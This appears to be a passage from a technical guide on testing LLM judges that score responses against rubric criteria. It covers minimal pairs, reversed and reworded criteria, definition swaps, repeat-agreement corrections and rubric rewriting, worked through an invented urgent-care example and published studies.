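The tester writes 20 pairs, and the judge scores each of the 40 responses in a separate conversation with the training prompt. The judge *separates* a pair if it passes the response that should pass and fails the other. These are the invented results:

| Requirement that differs | Pairs | Separated |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | 8 | 3 |
| Same-day care in person | 6 | 5 |
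| Warning sign stated or implied | 6 | 3 |
| All | 20 | 11 |

The judge passes both responses in each of the nine pairs it fails to separate, so it still gets 31 of the 40 individual verdicts right (78%). That figure makes the judge look better than it is, because a judge that passed every response would get half of the verdicts right without separating any pair.

The judge's restatement included all three requirements, so it didn't indicate that the judge would enforce one much more strictly than the others. But with so few cases, a judge equally good at reasons and same-day care would still produce a gap at least as wide as 3 of 8 versus 5 of 6, in the same direction, about one time in eight.

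Which pairs the judge separates is more informative than how many. The transcripts suggested that it counts a reason as given if a reader could work it out, so the tester chose warning signs that would check this. In five of the eight reason pairs, most readers could guess why the sign is dangerous, as with red streaks or chest pain. In the other three they probably couldn't, as with new specks in the vision of one eye, which can indicate a detached retina. The judge separates exactly those three, which would happen once in 56 times if its three successes were spread over the eight pairs at random. The five pairs it fails to separate include the one with the response that ends "to be on the safe side", so the judge's answer to the probe predicted its behaviour better than its restatement did.

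The warning-sign pairs fit the same explanation. A reader told to watch for an arm that "stops looking normal" can imagine redness or swelling, and the judge accepts three such hints. Both weaknesses may therefore come from one misreading, in which the judge credits a response with whatever a reader could infer from it.

The better result on same-day care doesn't contradict this, because the failing responses there say "this week," which rules out the required meaning, while those in the other groups only leave something out. For a fair comparison, the tester could add same-day care pairs in which the failing response omits the timing but a reader could guess it.

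The transcripts left open whether the judge takes "urgent care" to mean a walk-in clinic. These pairs suggest it does not, since it passes three responses that should pass and that send the user to a family doctor or an emergency department. In the one pair it fails to separate, it wrongly accepts a call to a nurse helpline, but a single error could be a slip.

### Noticing changes and ignoring irrelevant ones

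A judge that changes its verdict after almost any edit could separate some pairs without understanding the criterion. The tester therefore adds pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as tone, and checks that both responses get the same verdict.

Chen and colleagues measured both abilities in seven judges, which had to decide whether a claim went beyond its evidence. Each judge gave a score, and the researchers set the cutoff between verdicts so that every judge kept its verdict after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that altered the meaning, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%.

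The judges reacted to 44.5% of edits that strengthened a word of quantity, but to only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". An average over all edits would hide this difference, just as the total of 11 out of 20 hides one in the invented test.

These figures are not a general estimate of judges' sensitivity, because overclaiming can be subtle, most of the models were small or inexpensive, and a looser cutoff would have caught more real changes but also raised more false alarms. The study does show that stable verdicts are weak evidence of understanding, since a judge that always answers "pass" is also perfectly stable.

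### Reversing or replacing the criterion

Changing the criterion while keeping the response the same tests whether the verdict depends on the criterion at all, since a judge might pass any answer that seems good.

The safest reversal is a strict negation: "The response does not tell the user when to seek urgent care, or does not explain why." Every verdict should then flip. An opposite such as "The response tells the user not to seek urgent care and explains why" is a weaker test, because an answer that never mentions urgent care fails both the original criterion and this opposite.

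This makes the low reversal rates in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (16.8% for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for LLaMA's) harder to interpret. In most of the remaining cases, the judge found that the response met neither version of the criterion (82.4% of all cases for Gemma and 64.7% for LLaMA). If the reversed criteria were often opposites rather than negations, many of those verdicts could be correct. Passing a response under both versions is harder to defend, but the judge did so in only 0.8% of cases for Gemma and 3.1% for LLaMA.

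The same study also kept the criterion fixed and reversed the response, much as in a minimal pair. The language model Mistral-7B wrote one response meant to satisfy a criterion and one meant to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs.

| Judge's verdicts | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Passed the satisfying response and failed the violating one | 37.7% |
| Passed both | 21.7% |
| Failed both | 22.7% |
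| Failed the satisfying response and passed the violating one | 17.8% |

About 60% of the individual verdicts matched the intended ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. Both verdicts were wrong in 88 pairs, which is surprising because a judge that overlooked the difference within a pair should have given the same verdict twice. Some of the pairs may have been faulty, although the researchers inspected them by hand. The models also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which lets their output vary between runs, so some verdicts may have changed by chance.

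The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and the older Mistral-7B wrote both the reversed criteria and the responses. The results are a reason to run the test on a judge, but they are weak evidence of how a current judge would perform.

Nobody appears to have repeated these reversals on current judges. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers on a scoring scale for judges including GPT-5.4, but this left the criterion's meaning unchanged. The closest test of a change in meaning is in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). The judges read records of AI agents' actions and decided whether the behaviour was safe under a written policy. The researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one about the same risks, for example by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations".

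With 200 records per judge, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 32.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 70.5% for DeepSeek V3.2, and was 59.0% for GPT-5.6-sol, the largest model tested. Of the 516 changes across five judges, 515 went from unsafe to safe, the correct direction. These judges clearly used the policy. But a general shift in strictness is easier to follow than a precise requirement, and a judge could become more lenient on reading "should avoid" while still misunderstanding a particular term.

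### Crossing two rules with two cases

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter test that varies both the rule and the case. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days, and another to keep it for at least 90 days. One company keeps its data for 400 days and another deletes it after 30. The first company breaks only the first rule and the second breaks only the second, so neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the verdict. The researchers built 200 such sets, and a judge had to get all four combinations in a set right.

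A small judge that had to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word) got none of the sets right, while guessing would have got 6.25% right. When the same judge could reason step by step, it got about 74% of a sample of 40 sets right. The comparison shows that the task is solvable and that a judge that gives verdicts without reasoning particularly needs this kind of test. It doesn't show that reasoning is necessary, because the reasoning also gave the judge far more computation and the researchers tried only one prompt.

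Sadhu and colleagues also tested Latent Policy Guard, a model built to apply whatever policy its user supplies. It cited the correct clause 91% to 95% of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour, its verdict changed in only 7.1% of cases. A judge may therefore quote the right requirement without applying it.

### Predicting verdicts from the criterion alone

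*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports training a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts on medical answers from the text of each criterion, without the answers. The classifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on passes and on fails) ranged from 80% to 88% depending on which model had written the answers, compared with 50% for chance.

But the verdicts of a perfect judge would also be partly predictable. Fewer answers will state an exact dose than give general advice, so a classifier can learn that answers usually fail criteria about exact doses. Answers failed the longer criteria in the study more often, as we would expect if those criteria required more. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* acknowledges that differences in difficulty could explain the result, and includes reversal tests for that reason.

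The classifier is still useful as a baseline. If it agrees with the author's verdicts across a rubric almost as often as the judge does, the judge's agreement is weak evidence that it read the responses properly. The crossed sets are designed to avoid this problem, and a classifier given only the rule or only the case performed exactly at chance on them.

### Reassigning definitions

A judge that seems to follow the author's definition of "urgent care" may be using the phrase's everyday meaning. To tell the two apart, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* reassigned the definitions in a codebook to different labels, so that a report of a march might fit the definition now labelled "rally". A model that follows the definitions should answer "rally", and one that relies on the labels' usual meanings should answer "march".

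The table gives the average results for Mistral-7B over ten such rearrangements, with 1,000 texts of each kind. In the remaining cases, the model gave another label or an unusable answer.

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| News reports of protests | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Reports of political violence | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

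In a smaller test, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions 24.5% of the time on both kinds of report, but never on the manifestos. It kept the original label more often on all three kinds of document.

Further training on human labels made two smaller models more accurate with the normal codebook on all three kinds of text. It also made them keep the original labels more often after the rearrangement, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. It reliably improved their use of the new definitions in only one of the six combinations of model and text type. A judge trained on an author's past verdicts could similarly agree with the author more often without getting better at reading a revised criterion.

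Labelled examples in the prompt can also interfere with the definitions. When the researchers swapped two definitions but left the old labels on the examples, Mistral-7B scored 0.37 on the violence reports (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect). When they changed the examples to match, it scored 0.74. An author who revises a definition should therefore check any examples in the prompt.

He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, found a similar contrast in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.63, but scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.19 after the researchers swapped the labels. Their prompts still contained some of the old label names, so conflicting instructions may explain part of the drop.

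Both studies used open-weight models that are now old. A model could also reasonably suspect a mistake in a codebook that defines a rally as a march. The test shows what a model relies on when its instructions conflict with ordinary usage, but it doesn't estimate how often the model errs when the two agree.

A tester can check whether the judge follows the criterion's definitions by adding an unusual one, for example that "urgent care" means any appointment within a month. A response that names a warning sign, explains it and recommends an appointment next week should then pass. If the judge fails it for not being urgent enough, the judge has probably used the everyday meaning instead of the definition.

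### Errors in the judge, the criterion or the labels

A disagreement between the judge and the author does not show which of them departed from the written criterion. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a codebook procedure that distinguishes the possible causes. (F1 is a common measure of agreement with human labels.) They look for a recurring error, take five to ten affected texts and ask what the written rule supports.

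| What the written rule supports | Source of the error |
|---|---|
| The human label | The model |
| The model's label, or similar texts have different human labels | The human labels |
| Neither label clearly, but a clarification of the existing rule would settle it | The codebook |
| Neither label, and settling it would take a new decision about the concept | An open question for the researchers |

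One of their codebooks classifies reports of political violence in Pakistan. Llama-3.3-70B labelled as assassinations many unexplained killings that human coders had put under "Other". The codebook defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but a clarification extended it to any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li attributed these errors to the codebook. The model also did badly on government attacks on civilians, but there the problem was inconsistent human labels. Nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different labels, so rewording the rule to raise the score would have been a mistake.

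The same questions show whether each of the invented judge's errors comes from the judge or from the criterion's wording. In three of the five reason pairs it failed to separate, the failing response gives no reason. The criterion requires a response that "explains why", which supports the author's reading, so the judge misread it. In the other two, the failing response includes something like "to be on the safe side". The criterion doesn't define what counts as an explanation, so the author's wording is at fault. The wording is also at fault in the warning-sign pairs, because "if your arm stops looking normal" does loosely tell the user when to seek care.

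### Why agreement scores can hide a misreading

Developers often check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a sample of ordinary responses. This check can miss even a serious misreading of the criterion if the sample contains few responses on which the judge's reading and the author's would lead to different verdicts.

Suppose the author labels 200 ordinary responses to health questions, of which 120 pass, 70 fail because they lack a warning sign or same-day care, and 10 fail only because they give no reason. A judge that ignored the reason but made no other errors would agree with the author on 190 of the 200, or 95%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would still be high at 0.89. On minimal pairs that differ only in the reason, the same judge would give both responses in every pair the same verdict.

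A judge can also reach high agreement with the labels in some public datasets without understanding the criterion. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess which of two responses was labeled better, using only surface features such as length and punctuation. Across four datasets, the predictors were right 54.7% to 67.4% of the time, with the highest figure on human votes. In RewardBench, the shorter answer was the right choice for 59.7% of pairs, although the benchmark's designers had tried to remove the advantage of longer answers. Sadhu and colleagues found that a model that only counted words, and never saw the rules, could solve four of seven public benchmarks for compliance with written rules.

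Low agreement with human raters can also mislead when the raters follow unwritten conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes a criterion for whether a reply is understandable, regardless of whether it is on topic or otherwise well formed. The human raters still failed replies that contradicted themselves. They passed 68.1% of replies, while Jev, which followed the more lenient text, passed 90.3%.

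Tai and Li give an example of how much such unwritten rules can affect agreement between coders. Researchers developed a codebook for politicians' claims of credit and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and discussion. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43.

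## Measuring whether verdicts survive a change of wording

The author of a criterion settles on one wording but could have expressed the same requirement in many others. If another choice would have changed the judge's verdicts, the reward depends partly on phrasing that the author may never have thought about. To find out, a tester rewrites the criterion without changing its meaning and checks whether the verdicts stay the same. (Reversing a criterion is the opposite test, because there the verdicts should change.)

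The invented criterion is "The response tells the user when to seek urgent care and explains why." The tester rewords it as "The user learns from the response when to seek urgent care, and why." The author agrees that both versions require the same thing.

### Two runs under each wording

Running the judge once with each wording isn't enough, because some verdicts would change even if the judge saw the identical prompt twice. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measure how much a judge varies on its own and subtract that. The procedure has four steps for each response:

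1. The judge scores the response under wording A.
2. The judge scores it again with the identical prompt.
3. The tester swaps in wording B, leaves everything else unchanged, and the judge scores the response.
4. The judge scores it again under wording B.

Repeat agreement, *R*, is the share of responses that get the same verdict twice under one wording, averaged over the two wordings. Agreement across wordings, *W*, is the share that get the same verdict in steps 1 and 3. The effect of the rewording is

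$$\Delta = W - R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\delta(a_i,b_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i}\big[\delta(a_i,a_i')+\delta(b_i,b_i')\big]$$

Here *a* and *a′* are the two verdicts on response *i* under wording A, *b* and *b′* are the two under wording B, and δ is 1 if two verdicts match and 0 if they don't.

In the invented example, the tester uses 200 ordinary responses to health questions. The judge repeats its verdict on 194 of them under wording A and on 190 under wording B, an average of 192, so *R* is 0.96. Its first verdicts under the two wordings match on 176 responses, so *W* is 0.88. The difference, *W* − *R*, is −0.08, or 16 responses. The wordings produce different verdicts on 24 responses, and the judge's own variation would account for about eight of these, though the calculation can't identify which eight. With only 200 responses, the estimated difference could be off by about 0.05 in either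 direction.

### Results for 25 judges

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges, accessed through six providers, on 880 items from existing datasets with human labels. Each item came with two of the five instructions for its task. For example, one instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asked whether it was "accurate". The table gives the average effect for each task, excluding judges whose repeat agreement was too low.

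| Task | Permitted answers | Judges included | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how coherent a summary is | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 20 | −0.045 |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | −0.034 |

Rewording lowered agreement on every task, and by far the most on the rating task. Much of the rating task's larger drop comes from the number of permitted answers, since a judge's answer can change in more ways on a five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted only whether a rating was at least 4, the drop in agreement shrank from 0.181 to 0.074. Most of the changed ratings moved by one point.

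The yes-or-no task is the closest to a pass-or-fail criterion, and the loss on that task was about six verdicts in 100. That figure may understate how much the wording matters, because a judge can become much less sure that a statement is accurate and still answer "yes", which the test records as no change.

### Why a noisy judge can look stable

Subtracting repeat agreement has a drawback, which a little algebra makes clear. Suppose a judge passes a given response with probability *p* under wording A and *q* under wording B. The expected effect for that response is

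$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p^2+(1-p)^2+q^2+(1-q)^2\big]=-(p-q)^2$$

If the judge always passes the response under A and always fails it under B, the loss is 1. If it passes the response 70% of the time under A and 30% under B, the pass rate differs by 40 percentage points, but the loss is only 0.16. The loss is small because the judge often disagrees with itself even when the wording stays the same, so rewording can't reduce agreement by much.

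Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret results with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excluded 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. They chose this limit after a pilot in which a wrongly set parameter lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect.

They saw the same thing when they ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent it the items in batches of 50. On the rating task, its repeat agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and the measured loss fell from 0.206 to 0.124. The judge looked less sensitive to wording even though it had become less reliable. This is another reason to test the judge in its training setup. If repeat agreement is low there, the tester can run each wording ten or more times and compare the pass rates.

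Without the subtraction, though, a noisy judge looks too sensitive to rewording. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts, and on that figure alone it would have looked like the least stable of their four main judges. But it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when the policy stayed the same. The excess was 1.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

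### Judges from the same company

Seven of the 25 judges in JudgeSense came from one company. Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so one shared weakness can look like seven independent pieces of evidence.

Bellibatlu and colleagues regard a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. The loss clearly exceeds 0.02 on all four tasks if the analysis treats all the judges as independent, but only on the rating and accuracy tasks if it groups them by company.

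Even judges from different companies can make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

### Errors in the withdrawn first version

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. Its 75 items were written into the program's code, although the paper described them as coming from benchmarks. In every choice between two candidates, the correct one came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfectly accurate and perfectly stable.

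One instruction asked whether a response contained factual errors, while the others asked whether it was correct. A "yes" to the first therefore meant the opposite of a "yes" to the others, and the test counted a judge that answered both correctly as inconsistent. Every judge appeared to change its verdicts at nearly the same rate, which suggested a fault in the test. A tester who rewords "The response explains why" as "The response fails to explain why" has to reverse the answers to one version before comparing them.

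In the first version, the researchers also concluded that the task matters more than the choice of judge. They based this on three models from one company, and dropped the claim when they found that the 25 judges differed from one another about as much as the tasks did.

### The prompt lottery

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models the original prompt for each of several judging tasks and four rewordings written by another model, which made 825 combinations across 12 datasets. When a judge received the same prompt five times, its verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, kappa fell to 0.24. The study's breakdown by criterion averages 0.40, so 0.24 may overstate the drop, but either figure shows poor agreement. Ten people who rated items under the same reworded instructions reached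 0.80.

Rewording may affect pass-or-fail verdicts less than these values suggest, because kappa can be low even when most verdicts match. The original prompt gave the same verdict as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but only 44.0% on graded scales.

The comparison with repeated prompts also depends on the temperature setting. Subasic and colleagues removed nearly all randomness from the judges' output. When they instead repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was only 0.39.

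They found no reliable way to pick a safe wording in advance. Prompts that a program rated as more similar in meaning did not produce more similar verdicts (correlation −0.11), and the wording whose verdicts best matched people's differed between datasets. They suggest using several wordings and accepting a verdict only if more than half of them produce it. On three datasets, this raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42–0.49 to 0.55–0.63.

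Part of that gain comes from leaving out difficult items on which no verdict had a majority. When Subasic and colleagues kept those items and used the average score for them, the correlations were between 0.51 and 0.61, and using the average score for every item did better on two of the datasets. The team didn't check whether running a single wording five times would have helped as much.

### Reversing the numbers on a scale

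A judge that follows the descriptions on a scale should choose the same description whichever number is attached to it. Kim and colleagues tested this by changing "5 = Excellent" to "1 = Excellent" and reversing the other levels to match. They then subtracted each new score from 6 to convert it back, and measured how far agreement dropped relative to the judge's agreement with itself across repeated runs on the original scale.

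They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Reversing the scale lowered agreement in 34 of the 35 combinations, and by more than 0.02 in 30 of them. On ratings of summaries, two judges looked about equally robust until the researchers took repeat agreement into account:

| Judge | Agreement after reversal | Repeat agreement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.808 | 0.977 | 0.169 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.819 | 0.862 | 0.042 |

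Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 is much less sensitive to the direction of the scale. That may be right, but GPT-5.4's repeat agreement is below the 0.90 that Bellibatlu and colleagues require, so noise could be hiding part of its loss. The evidence against Gemma-4-31B is more solid because that model almost always repeats its scores.

Averaging the scores from both directions brought judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations, though it requires a second run for each response. The judges also tended to be steadier on criteria they could check against a source. For six of the seven, scores changed least when rating whether a summary was consistent with the original article. Kim and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, since safety was one of the more affected criteria despite being fairly explicit.

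### Negations, exceptions and translation

An author can state a pass-or-fail criterion positively or negatively. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional support conversations in four forms: a requirement, the same requirement as a negation, a requirement that applies only under a condition, and that condition expressed as an exception. Each form had a Korean and an English version. Six inexpensive judges from three companies applied the criteria to 60 translated conversations and 144 short constructed cases.

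Judges from different companies agreed with each other less on Korean criteria than on English ones (kappa of 0.687 compared with 0.745). The odds that two judges disagreed were 5.6 times as high for the other three forms as for plain positive statements. Individual judges also gave different verdicts on two forms with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. At least one verdict in each of those pairs must be wrong, so the test reveals errors without human labels.

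In one case, a counsellor had summarised the conversation in the final turn, as the criterion required. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the counsellor under the positive Korean form and both English forms. Under the negated Korean form, which read "does not finish the final turn without summarizing", the judge correctly noted the summary but failed the counsellor. Someone who read only its explanation would have found no mistake in how it understood the conversation.

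Some of the changed verdicts are probably noise, because the judges' verdicts also varied when the same prompt was repeated, and Han and Kim did not subtract this variation. On the constructed cases with Korean criteria, the rate of changed verdicts ranged from 3.8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most consistent judge on repeated prompts, to 24.3% for GPT-5.4 nano, the least consistent. The results may also favour the Claude judges, because a Claude model wrote all the criteria and no person checked them before the experiment.

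Han and Kim expected judges from the same company to agree with each other more, but found almost no difference (0.005). This doesn't contradict JudgeSense's grouping of judges by company, because two models can disagree on many individual verdicts and still lose a similar amount of agreement when someone rewords the prompt.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

All these results depend on the rewording having kept the meaning. If it didn't, a judge that reads both versions correctly will change some verdicts, and those changes will count as failures.

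The assumption that two wordings ask for the same judgment is often doubtful. In one pair from the prompt lottery study, one prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and the other asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A rambling answer that a patient reader can work out arguably meets the first description but not the second. When people rated whether pairs of prompts in that study required the same task, the average was 76 out of 100. Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check the format of their instructions but did not have anyone confirm that each pair asks for the same judgment.

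Translation can also change a criterion's meaning. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) compares a translated set of medical criteria with a version adapted for Japan, using the same responses. One translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 responses met it, but 48 did once it required the Japanese number instead. Where a language model had only retranslated the criteria, 10.7% of verdicts changed, not far above the 7.3% that changed when the judge regraded identical text.

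Weng and colleagues have the most careful procedure. Three people compared each reworded policy with the original and checked whether six things had stayed the same:

- how strong the obligation is, such as "must" or "should"
- which situations the policy covers
- which exceptions it allows
- who has to prove what
- what the judge should decide by default
- how much risk counts as a violation

A rewording passed only if all three people agreed on all six points. They accepted 97% at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest. Even with approved rewordings, moving the exceptions to the start of the policy made DeepSeek V3.2 change 9.1% more verdicts than it did on repeats. GPT-5.6-sol, the largest judge, changed no more verdicts than it did on repeats. Results for one policy may not carry over to another, because GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges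 with one policy and the most sensitive with a second.

A reward criterion's author should check each rewording against the written record before seeing the verdicts. Suppose the tester proposes, "The response tells the user when to seek emergency care and gives a reason." The author rejects it because "emergency care" could exclude a same-day visit to a family doctor, and because "to be on the safe side" is arguably a reason even if it explains nothing. The author also rejects a version that spells out what counts as an explanation, because that edit is meant to improve the criterion, so a change in the verdicts would be welcome.

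### Is prompt sensitivity a scoring error?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score answers. Many benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options or search its output for an exact string. A right answer in an unexpected form is then marked wrong, and a new prompt can change the form of a model's answers without changing their content.

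One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompts, and scored the answers both with the usual method and with an AI judge that decided whether each answer matched the correct one. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the usual scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the prompt versions, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open-weight models was also more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92. People who marked samples of the answers largely agreed with the judge.

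Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this finding is about the models taking the test. Hua and colleagues reworded the questions but kept the judge's instructions fixed, so they did not measure the effect of changing the judge's own prompt. Their judge was also given the correct answer, which makes its task much easier than deciding whether a response "explains why".

The reply is right about what each study measured, but scoring errors can affect tests of judges too. JudgeSense counts a verdict that its program can't read as a disagreement. On the passage task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unreadable output 32.7% of the time under one wording and 12.2% under the other, and the researchers concluded that its apparent loss of 0.158 was not evidence about wording. Weng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's excess of changed verdicts was 7.6% if they left out unreadable output and 26.6% if they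 counted it as changed. A tester should therefore report unreadable verdicts and refusals separately. They still matter in training, because the reward program has to handle them.

The judges in these studies gave short answers from a fixed list, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain most of the remaining effect. The objection still weakens any claim that current models are sensitive to wording in general, as does GPT-5.6-sol's result.

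### Locking the rubric

If wording affects verdicts, one remedy is to keep the wording constant. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called RULERS. A language model first turns the rubric into a detailed specification, including a checklist of about 20 items and rules about what evidence each item needs. The system stores the specification with a hash, a short code that would reveal any later change to the text, and uses the same specification for every response.

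The judge marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present and quotes the response in support. A program checks that the quotations appear in the response. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored responses then converts the results to the human scale.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS's scores for student essays agreed with human scores at 0.71 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.46 when the judge simply read the rubric and gave a score. Converting those rubric-only scores to the human scale, as RULERS does, raised agreement to 0.54, so the conversion explains only part of the gain. RULERS's agreement with human scores also stayed fairly steady when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the original rubric.

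The evidence that locking itself helps is weaker. Without locking, agreement with human scores fell by 0.02 to 0.07 on all four datasets, but no drop was large relative to its statistical uncertainty. RULERS was not the best method for every judge and dataset.

Locking makes the judge apply the same text to every response, which is useful in a long training run, but it does not show that another equally good wording would have produced the same verdicts. The specification is itself a model's interpretation of the rubric. For instance, the essay rubric used a single overall score, and the model divided it into four separate qualities. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that faults in a vague or mistaken rubric can carry over into the specification. The author should therefore check the specification as carefully as a rewording before locking it.

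### Stable verdicts that are wrong

These measures of agreement don't check verdicts against the correct ones, so a judge that gets every response wrong would still get a perfect stability score if its verdicts were the same under each wording. The judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* seldom changed its verdict when the criterion's meaning was reversed, so it might well look stable under a harmless rewording too.

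Agreement between several judges doesn't solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, on the items that all nine judges got wrong, about half of the errors involved seeing a contradiction where there was none. Comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed this shared tendency. Clarifying a rubric can also make judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people, as happened in *Agreement Without Alignment*.

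In the invented example, ten of the 200 responses fail only because they give no reason for seeking care. The judge passes seven of them in all four runs. These seven count towards the judge's high agreement between runs, even though they are the errors that the minimal pairs exposed. The tester can find them only by comparing the stable verdicts with the author's.

The verdicts that change can also help reveal gaps in the criterion's wording. Weng and colleagues separated changes on clear cases from changes on cases where human labels depended on how strictly people applied the policy. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all changes under approved rewordings were on clear cases, although some of these would have happened if the same wording had been run again. Of the 24 invented responses whose verdicts differ between the wordings, the tester finds that 15 give something like "it's best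 to be careful" as the reason. The minimal pairs revealed the same gap in the criterion's wording, so the author can't attribute those 15 changes to the judge alone.

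## Rewriting the criterion, testing again and deciding when to stop

According to the tests, the invented judge's errors came partly from the judge itself, which gives credit for unstated reasons, and partly from the author's wording. The author can now rewrite the criterion, and the tester then has to check whether the new wording works.

### Matching the change to the error

| What the tests found | Change | In the urgent-care example |
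|---|---|---|
| The judge passes responses that meet only some of the requirements | Split the criterion | Separate criteria for the sign, the care and the reason |
| A term has several meanings | Define it | "Urgent care" becomes care in person on the same day |
| A term has an uncertain boundary | Add examples and counterexamples | "Red streaks" is specific, "stops looking normal" is not |
| The judge accepts something the author would reject | State the exclusion | No credit for a reason the reader has to work out |
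| The judge makes errors although the wording is clear | Change the judge | A stronger model, or more reasoning before the verdict |

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar list of repairs. A language model compares a rubric with an expert's comments on a text, then splits or narrows criteria that are too broad, clarifies when a criterion applies and merges duplicates. It doesn't change criteria that already fit the comments, which is sensible because any edit can introduce a new misreading.

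*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires a response to name George Washington as the first US president and to mention his two terms. Its guidelines split this into two criteria. Under the same guidelines, a criterion should include the facts a judge needs, so "mentions the capital city of Canada" should also state that the capital is Ottawa. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) sets a stricter test for splitting, under which each final criterion contains exactly one requirement that a response can fail independently.

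The author replaces the urgent-care criterion with three:

1. "The response names at least one specific warning sign, such as red streaks or chest pain. Phrases such as 'if it gets worse' do not count."
2. "The response tells the user to get medical care in person on the same day if the warning sign appears. A family doctor, a clinic, an emergency department or an ambulance counts. A telephone helpline does not."
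3. "The response states what the warning sign could indicate. Give no credit for a reason that the reader has to work out, or for a general phrase such as 'to be on the safe side'."

Examples usually help, but not always. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores with human scores using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters order the same items (1 is the same order, 0 is no relation). When GPT-4o scored word choice in one set of essays, using a separate call for each criterion, its tau was 0.45. Adding context and three sample essays raised this to 0.55, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's tau from 0.55 to 0.51. On a second task, checking whether responses followed instructions, examples made almost no difference for GPT-4o, possibly because they illustrated different instructions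 from the ones it was checking. An author should therefore choose examples close to the cases the judge gets wrong.

Separate calls had a larger effect on that second task, where GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.17 with all the questions in one call to 0.46 with one question per call. Both judges are now old. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three more recent judges on two datasets and found that accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between the two arrangements, so separate calls may no longer justify their cost.

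Changing the judge makes sense only if the wording already settles the case. Better reasoning can't supply a trade-off the rubric omits, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* points out. The tester has to repeat the earlier tests with any new judge.

### How splitting changes the reward

Splitting a criterion can change the reward even if every verdict is correct. Suppose the original urgent-care criterion had a weight of 6, and each of the three new ones has a weight of 2. A response that names a sign and recommends same-day care but gives no reason would have earned nothing under the original criterion, but it earns 4 points under the new ones.

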